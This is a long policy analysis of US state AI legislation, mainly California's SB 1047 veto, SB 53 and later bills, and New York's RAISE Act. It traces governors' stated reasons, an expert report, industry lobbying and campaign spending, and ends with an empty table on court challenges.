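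Voters were less clear about who should regulate. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to set AI policy and 25% preferred the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government alone. Neither question let people choose both. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a survey that did offer that choice, and that also asked about a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. In that survey, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and more Republicans opposed the ban (50%) than supported it (31%). Common Sense Media campaigns for children's online safety and opposed the ban, so its poll too came from an interested party.

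### Support for transparency duties in 2026

A July 2026 poll of Massachusetts voters covered rules much like those California and New York had passed, while Massachusetts legislators were debating their own frontier bill. According to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), voters generally supported a list of nine rules. Under these rules, companies would have to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, update their safety plans at least once a year, protect employees who report dangers, and pay up to $1 million for each violation. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which works on such laws, told GBH that people feel "a little powerless" about the speed of AI and want their representatives to act.

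The Massachusetts result shows that transparency duties are popular, but not that voters prefer them to stricter rules. In the July 2024 poll, 60% of Californians called SB 1047 "just right", 25% said it was not aggressive enough, and 14% said it was too aggressive. At the time, the bill still had its strictest clauses on releases and liability, though the poll described only some of them. Massachusetts voters also approved of a weaker law when asked about it two years later.

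## What the governors said, and the California expert report

Newsom and Hochul both rejected a conditional prohibition that legislators had passed by large majorities, and both gave reasons in writing. In California, Newsom's reasons do little to explain how SB 53 differs from SB 1047. His first objection to SB 1047 was to its compute threshold, which SB 53 kept. He did not specifically object to the conditional prohibition, the audits or the damages, all of which SB 53 left out.

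### The SB 1047 veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that cost and training compute are poor measures of danger. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 1047 would indeed not have covered a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold, no matter what the model could do.

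But a gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a bill, and the veto left the large models uncovered too. The argument supports a veto only if regulating large models would make people careless about small ones, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill did not restrict functions and addressed only whether a model was safe to release.

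The reply describes the text correctly. A company that used a covered model to sort email had no separate duty for that use. But a developer that had to withhold a model because it could help make a weapon would also have withheld the email tool, so Newsom had a point about the burden. His alternative doesn't suit the harms SB 1047 covered, though, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only an ordinary chatbot, not a system installed in a laboratory or a power plant.

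Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a governor could want a law that covers models of every size but only in risky uses, though Newsom did not outline such a law.

Finally, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning a study of how its capabilities are developing and where they are likely to lead. But he accepted most of the case for a frontier law, even though he vetoed this one. He did not demand proof of harm, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

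To show he was willing to regulate, Newsom cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the number as 17 but lists 18. At least half deal with AI-made images, voices or recordings, including the three election deepfake bills, two bills on child sexual abuse material and one on digital replicas of dead performers.

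Some bills on the list don't fit Newsom's description. One only defines artificial intelligence, and another sets up a working group on AI in schools. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, whatever people use the system for. Newsom signed it before he vetoed SB 1047, so he was already willing to accept a bill covering general-purpose AI if it required only disclosure.

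### The case for acting before harm occurs

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill.

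The experts divided the risks of AI by the strength of the evidence. Evidence of harm was already clear for scams, nonconsensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. It was growing but still unclear for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, loss of control over AI systems, and large effects on jobs. Sexual deepfake and biometric laws address harms from the first group, while the frontier bills address risks from the second. Political disinformation is in neither group, although 20 states had passed election deepfake laws by the end of 2024.

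Bommasani and colleagues argued against governments waiting for the second group of harms to occur. They observed that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Their definition of evidence includes simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The California expert report's historical cases are mostly about delay and concealment. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers had warned about weak security years earlier, but by the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was hard to change. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while funding public statements that emphasized doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers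 projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish far more about their risks than tobacco and oil companies did. Others wanted more examples of regulation that had failed. The working group replied that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The cases do support the narrower point that a company that profits from a product may know more about its dangers than the government does, and may not share what it knows.

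The group could not give Newsom a firm forecast because experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view. But it found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

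California's bill thus became weaker between September 2024 and September 2025, even though the evidence of catastrophic risk became stronger. If lack of evidence had been the main obstacle to SB 1047, one would expect a stronger bill. However, evidence that a danger exists doesn't show how to measure it. Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for evaluating models as new and ad hoc, and recommended policies that would generate better evidence. That is a good reason to start with reports and disclosure, and it fits the explanation that nobody knew what else to require.

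### "Trust but verify"

The group's approach was to rely on developers' knowledge of their own models but have others check their claims. It recommended more disclosure about where training data come from, how developers reduce risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and what happens once people use the models. In 2024, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% on one index for openness about reducing risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use. The group generally preferred publication to confidential reports, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harms before officials do.

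The California expert group considered disclosure alone insufficient, since a developer can disclose only what it knows and may describe that selectively. Outside evaluators are independent, more numerous than a company's own staff, and more varied in background. But many developers' terms of service forbid the necessary research, so an evaluator who exposes a flaw risks losing access to the model or being sued. The group therefore favored a safe harbor, a legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest.

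The California expert report proposed mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It recommended defining incidents narrowly at first, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and widening the definition as officials learn more. Officials would also need staff to investigate, and could not assume that companies would comply. Even mandatory systems in other fields, such as those for reporting reactions to vaccines, miss many cases.

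The advice on thresholds bears most directly on the veto. Bommasani and colleagues compared four ways to decide which developers a law should cover:

| Basis | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Can spare small businesses | Misses small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | A weak guide to risk that soon goes out of date |
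| The model's abilities | Results on a test of hacking skill | Measures the danger more directly | Results come only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Shows how many people depend on it | Known only after release, and sometimes not even to the developer |

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised against using training compute alone and suggested it might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. This supports Newsom's view that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it doesn't support refusing to use compute at all.

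None of the group's eight main principles calls for models to reach a set level of safety before release. The group did praise one set of strict product standards, California's building code, which limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches and has not stopped people from building houses. But developing that code took much trial and error, and no one had comparable experience with frontier models.

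### Which objections SB 53 met

Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, after the group had finished its work. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* concludes that the group's recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers clearly influenced the drafting. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the law "builds on the work of this report". He saw an opportunity for California to offer a blueprint beyond its borders, and encouraged the legislature to align the law with any federal standards that were adopted, without lowering the bar set by SB 53.

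Newsom did not mention the compute threshold in this message. His office also omitted it from its summary of the law in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Compared with what Newsom had demanded a year earlier, the law's record is mixed at best:

| Newsom's position in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
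|---|---|
| Compute and cost are poor measures of danger | Keeps the compute threshold, drops the cost test, and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties |
| Small, specialized models may be just as dangerous | Still does not cover them |
| Rules should depend on where a system is used | Covers a model whatever its use |
| Rules need empirical evidence | Follows an expert report |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Requires yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can adopt |
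| Bad actors should face severe consequences | Allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 clearly met only the demand for evidence. It is arguably worse at keeping pace with the technology than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold starting in 2027. SB 53's maximum penalty is also much lower.

Opponents of regulation noticed that SB 53 still applied to models instead of uses. In *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Lima-Strong quotes Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who praised parts of the law but objected to "regulating how the technology is developed". Newsom had made a similar complaint in 2024, but he still signed SB 53.

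The experts had accepted compute as a first filter, which may have changed the governor's mind. But they had advised following it with a closer look, and SB 53 applies its basic duties based on compute alone. For the heavier duties it adds annual revenue, a general measure of company size of the kind they had warned might miss important developers. They allowed that such a measure could suit a law meant to spare startups, which was one of SB 53's aims. Even so, a governor most concerned with matching the rules to the danger would have had reason to object again.

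The more likely explanation is that Newsom cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how the bill determined who had them. A crude threshold does little damage if the companies it covers only have to publish a document, and much more if they can be forbidden to release a product. On this reading, his objection to the threshold was sincere but depended on the duties it triggered. He may also have had reasons he did not write down, including industry pressure.

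SB 53 also adopted only part of the experts' approach. It required publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no outside audit, so most of what developers said would go unverified. In the governor's announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

California added the missing provisions for assessing AI safety risks in September 2026 with SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney, its author, said that it put one of the panel's primary recommendations into law, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law sets requirements for the assessors' expertise, methods and independence, but the developers that most need an assessment can still decline it. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to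 Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Hochul's memorandum on the RAISE Act

Hochul gave a much shorter explanation. In her approval memorandum, as quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had therefore agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications", including standardized criteria for safety frameworks and a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

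The complaint about specificity was fair, since the original act never defined the "unreasonable risk" that would bar a release. Hochul could have asked for a definition, or for a list of tests and safeguards that would be sufficient, but the amendment removed the prohibition instead. The amended act specifies in more detail what developers must write about, and lets them decide how safe a model must be.

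"Clarifications" is also an odd word for an amendment that replaced nearly the whole act. City & State reported that Hochul's opening proposal was almost identical to SB 53, which suggests she wanted California's law from the start, not just clearer wording for New York's. A shared text helps companies that operate in both states because they can follow one set of rules, but that is an argument for making the laws uniform rather than more specific.

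Berman and Oberfield mention that Hochul signed two use restrictions earlier the same month. One covers advertisements that use AI deepfakes without telling consumers, and the other covers using dead people's names and likenesses to sell products. Like Newsom in 2024, she approved rules for particular uses of AI within weeks of rejecting a prohibition on dangerous models.

### Vetoes of narrower bills

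A bill limited to one application can still be vetoed. On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* gives encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual exchanges as examples.

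AB 1064 dealt with one use, one vulnerable group and harms that had already occurred, a focus that SB 1047 lacked, according to Newsom's 2024 veto message. In his veto message for AB 1064, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), Newsom referred to "disturbing instances" of chatbots behaving inappropriately or dangerously with users. He vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, when young people needed to learn how to use AI safely.

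The worry was reasonable, because a chatbot that can discuss almost anything can probably be made to say something harmful, and a company would struggle to show that it was not foreseeably capable of doing so. Axios reported in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that critics also feared the bill would require chatbots to give factually accurate answers, which would leave companies and regulators to decide what is true. Axios also reported that it was unclear what changes would have satisfied Newsom.

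Newsom had already signed a milder bill on the same subject. SB 243 requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report on those procedures to the state's public health department. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. As with SB 1047 and SB 53, he rejected a rule that made a product's release depend on what it might do and accepted one that relied mainly on procedures and reports.

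Newsom was more tolerant of practical problems when a bill required disclosure. On the day he vetoed AB 1064, he signed AB 853, which strengthens the state's rules for identifying AI-generated content. Some critics had warned that parts of it might be technically difficult and could harm users' privacy. Newsom asked the legislature to fix these problems the following year, before the law took effect. He could have signed SB 1047 or AB 1064 and asked for fixes in the same way, although a mistake in a prohibition would have harmed companies more.

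The pattern did not hold in 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes two bills Newsom signed that September. SB 1119, which AB 1064's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped write, limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the bill. AB 1709 requires social media companies to either remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

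AB 1709 is a conditional prohibition, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that it would effectively ban social media for everyone under 16. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a very similar fear less than a year earlier. One difference is that a company can tell whether its app has infinite scroll but cannot easily predict everything a chatbot might say. Newsom may be willing to sign a prohibition when the forbidden feature is easy to identify. It is equally possible that his view of children's technology hardened.

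Even a disclosure rule for a single use can be vetoed, as happened in Louisiana. In June 2024 Governor Jeff Landry vetoed two election deepfake bills on the same day. HB 154 would have banned realistic fakes made to deceive voters or injure a candidate's reputation, with fines of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison, according to the Louisiana Legislature. SB 97, which would only have required a disclosure, had passed the Senate 37–0 and the House 78–21, according to LegiScan's *LA SB97* (2024).

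Landry, a Republican, wrote that HB 154 raised serious First Amendment concerns and that the law on the subject was "far from settled" (Office of the Governor of Louisiana, 2024). In a separate letter, he raised similar concerns about SB 97 and asked for a thorough study of the technology before the state acted. Three months later, Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a very different bill partly on the same ground, that the state did not yet know enough.

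StateScoop noted that other states had passed similar deepfake bills without much controversy, so Landry's vetoes were unusual. Louisiana enacted an election deepfake law in June 2026, even though judges had by then blocked such laws in California and Hawaii, making the constitutional risk easier to see than in 2024.

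## Lobbying and campaign money

Neither Newsom nor Hochul cited industry pressure as a reason for rejecting a conditional prohibition. But companies had asked in writing for many of the changes that followed, in one case specifying the exact number of days. Their letters make it likely that industry shaped the frontier laws. It is harder to tell why legislators and governors agreed, since some of the criticism was sound and much of the bargaining was private.

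### The two sides on SB 1047

By the time of Newsom's veto, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047, according to San Francisco Public Press. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did. But members do not always agree with their trade groups.

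Investors campaigned more publicly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter from more than 130 founders warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This warning was misleading because the perjury clause it referred to punished only willful false statements to the state.

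OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's argument applied to any state frontier bill, so no amendment could have answered it. In a joint letter with other trade associations and think tanks, NetChoice (2024) also wrote that amendments could not fix the bill's basic flaw, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

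Opposition from Newsom's own party may have mattered more to him. Roll Call (2024) counted eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation among the critics. One of them, Representative Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did back the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially contained only those two parts.

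The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later asked to help lead his expert group, opposed it. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in favor, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Elon Musk also backed the bill, though he described the decision as a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024).

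### Written objections and deleted clauses

Anthropic took a position between the two camps. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety framework, but the state would not dictate the content. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish a company only for failing to publish or follow its framework, for lying about it, or for creating an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the company would share liability if defects in its framework had contributed. Apart from the liability provision, the proposal closely resembles SB 53, which Newsom signed 14 months later.

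Wiener made some of these changes in August and acknowledged that many of his amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

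Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a more hostile letter on August 2. The table compares the main objections from these letters with what happened to each provision:

| Objection to SB 1047 | Who raised it | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Removed | None |
| Penalties for perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Removed | None |
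| Fines for inadequate safeguards before any harm | Anthropic | Mostly removed | Only for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
| Court orders to delete a model | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Removed | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren | Kept | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept | Dropped |
| Identity checks on cloud computing customers | Anthropic | Kept | Dropped |
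| Incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic | Kept | 15 days in most cases |
| Whistleblower rules covering contractors | Anthropic | Kept | Dropped |
| New liability for damages | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept | Dropped |
| Coverage based on training compute | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept | Kept |
| State regulation of frontier models | OpenAI | Kept | Kept |

SB 53 met ten of these twelve objections, but that is weaker evidence of the opponents' influence than it seems, because they objected to so much of SB 1047 that almost any deletion would have matched someone's letter. Exact figures are better evidence. Anthropic asked for the 72-hour deadline to be extended to 15 days, and SB 53 adopted that deadline. Anthropic also proposed that the bill cover a company modifying someone else's covered model only if the company spent at least $10 million, and a $10 million test appeared in the August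 text.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to new liability, while Anthropic wanted companies to share responsibility for catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz's less demanding position prevailed. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. That warning also applies to SB 53, which lets developers decide what their frameworks contain.

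### Late changes to SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after Wiener removed its audit requirement. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Other companies were less enthusiastic but no longer hostile. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to Lima-Strong. Google took no public position. Two trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, had still asked Newsom to veto the bill.

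SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press. Over the next two months, legislators cut the maximum fine for a catastrophe from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the whistleblower protections. They also weakened the duty to report stolen model weights, which in the July draft applied even if no one was hurt.

One change made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or injuries, and the final law lowered the figure to 50. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where he got the number, since 100 seemed like a lot.

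Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the cuts. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". San Francisco Public Press (2026) later reported that the legislature had also refused to release its correspondence with companies, citing an exemption in the state's open records law.

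### What the spending figures show

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September 2024, the quarter in which SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it, up from an average of about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year. CalMatters (2024) found that most of the $10.7 million went to two groups that advertised against bills to make platforms pay for news. Google gave $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, which left just under $1 million for everything else. Google's filing lists more than 30 bills and does not divide the spending among them.

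Wiener thought Google's lobbying focused more on the news bills. He said its effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" in the Capitol and took place more online.

The figures for 2025, from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), also cover many bills:

| Company | California lobbying in 2025 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | Mild approval after signing |
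| Google | More than $3.5 million | None in public |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | Critical |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | In favor |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | Mild approval after signing |

A company's spending is a poor measure of its opposition to the bill. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI but supported the bill, and some of Andreessen Horowitz's spending may reflect its large interests in cryptocurrency.

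Campaign money may have put more pressure on legislators. In July 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly, Meta put $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who favor less regulation of AI. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that such a fund has a "chilling effect" even on legislators it never targets.

California also requires officials to disclose donations that companies make to nonprofits at the officials' request. Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and several legislators. Google made one in June, at Wiener's request, but it was for $10,000, which is too small to explain much about SB 53. A spokesperson for Newsom said these payments do not influence decisions.

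New York's figures are less complete. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (December 2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending in the state on bills like the RAISE Act.

### The RAISE Act between June and December 2025

The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, made concessions before the bill passed. As introduced, it required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores said New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, so its opponents had much to gain from the private negotiations that followed.

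Both sides had access to Hochul while she considered the bill. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul's reelection campaign that drew AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC. Tech:NYC opposed the bill, and Conway was a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that also opposed it. San Francisco Public Press, which describes these events, gives no total for the San Francisco trip.

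The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on online ads in the weeks before Hochul's decision and sent New Yorkers texts saying the act would destroy jobs. Gounardes joked that the act would destroy rainbows and leave children without ice cream, according to these ads and texts. He also said he and Bores had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

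Hochul treated her opening proposal, the near-copy of SB 53, as her best offer, and the talks appeared to reach a stalemate, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState mentions reports that she threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused the offer.

Legislators then won back parts of their bill in negotiations, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had wanted to replace with California's 15 days. Companies would have to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, instead of waiting until they were certain. Safety frameworks would have to explain how a developer "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in Hochul's draft. A new state office would oversee the law.

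They did not win back the conditional prohibition or the rule that based coverage on computing costs. That rule could have covered developers in China and elsewhere that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. On California's approach, Gounardes said of Hochul's office that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that".

Hochul's reasons are still unclear, because she would have made the same proposal if she had only wanted the two states' laws to match. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, according to IAPP. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction", although the company had argued 16 months earlier that frontier models were a federal matter. Like Newsom, OpenAI seems to have found state regulation easier to accept once the duties were lighter.

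### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In October, Bores announced a run for Congress in Manhattan. In November, before Hochul had decided whether to sign Bores's RAISE Act, the group targeted him and attacked the bill as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws".

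About $8 million was spent against Bores. Super PACs that favor AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026).

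Leading the Future does not deserve credit for the result. Bores's allies outspent it by more than two to one, and Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores and told both groups of AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

The campaign may have had more effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Bracy, who campaigns for AI regulation, agrees with him about how such spending influences politicians, although his trade group opposed SB 1047 and SB 53.

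Hochul signed the RAISE Act six months before Bores lost the primary, so only the earlier threat against him could have influenced her. No public evidence shows that it did. By June 2026, super PACs favoring safety rules had overtaken those favoring lighter regulation, spending nearly $28 million on that year's elections against $22 million.

### Who pays for use restrictions

AI companies had little reason to fight most election deepfake laws, since the small burden of labeling falls on campaigns. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI named deepfakes and bias in hiring as subjects on which states could legislate. Lofgren similarly contrasted the bill's "hypothetical existential risks" with deepfakes and discrimination, which she considered demonstrable. Although OpenAI accepted state laws on such subjects in general, it was among the companies that lobbied in the same year as its letter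 against Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination by automated systems, according to KQED.

That bill is also the closest comparison for biometric laws like Illinois's, which impose costs on ordinary businesses. It failed after almost 100 companies opposed it, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drugmaker Pfizer. SB 1047 did not draw opposition from such a range of industries. There is less direct evidence of lobbying against biometric bills, but a law that lets any worker sue gives the same kinds of companies a similar reason to oppose it.

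AI developers also resist use restrictions that apply to their own products. Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. Both worked on many bills, including AB 1064, the restriction on companion chatbots for minors that Newsom later vetoed. Bauer-Kahan, its author, said opponents hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her, which no one had done before. Much of the industry's opposition to use restrictions therefore also seems to depend on who bears the cost.

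### The case that the critics were right

Legislators may have made many of these changes because they were improvements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributed SB 1047's final text to "months of constructive engagement" with industry, academics and open-source developers, according to the Office of Senator Wiener. As a sponsor of the bill, the group had reasons to describe the concessions favorably, but several of the objections were strong.

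SB 1047 would have required an officer to swear, under penalty of perjury, to the size of risks that nobody could measure well. Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Anthropic argued against fixed standards, noting that its leaders had spent months writing a safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built frontier models could easily have required the wrong precautions.

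This defense works better for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 than for the late changes to SB 53. California's expert group recommended outside assessments in June 2025, and legislators removed the audits three months later. The new rule on stolen model weights is even harder to defend. The experts did advise starting with a narrow definition of incidents, but the theft of a frontier model is a serious incident. A thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and an early report gives officials a chance to respond before anyone is hurt. Lobbying is the more plausible explanation for these two changes, although no document identifies who asked for them.

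### California's AB 2013 as a comparison

AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. It is a useful check because it was a disclosure bill from the start and never banned releasing models, so critics could not have been trying to remove such a ban. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced how the bill changed in 2024.

The first revisions expanded what companies had to disclose, adding personal information and statistics about the data. Opponents then complained that the bill was technically difficult to comply with, used vague terms and threatened trade secrets. A committee narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". After further objections, the Senate allowed companies to give general ranges for the amount of data and exempted some uses, such as operating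 aircraft. Later amendments limited the bill to generative AI and to a system's original developer.

Organized objections thus preceded cuts in a bill with much lower stakes, which suggests that California often writes AI laws this way and not just frontier bills. Some of the changes were reasonable, since the early definition of AI was broad. But the complaint about vagueness was followed by a vaguer duty, much as happened after Hochul's complaint about specificity.

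In their first disclosures under AB 2013, OpenAI and Google published brief, general statements, while Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the companies' disclosures was specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright.

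## Court rulings and federal attempts to override state law

Opponents have blocked state AI laws in court even when those laws passed almost unanimously. Hawaii's election deepfake bill passed the state House unanimously and drew one no vote in the Senate, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented the challengers. A federal judge struck the law down 18 months after the governor signed it. Minnesota's ban on nudification services also drew only one no vote in the whole legislature, according to the Minnesota Attorney General. An appeals court suspended it after two months.

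| Law | Challengers | Main legal question | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
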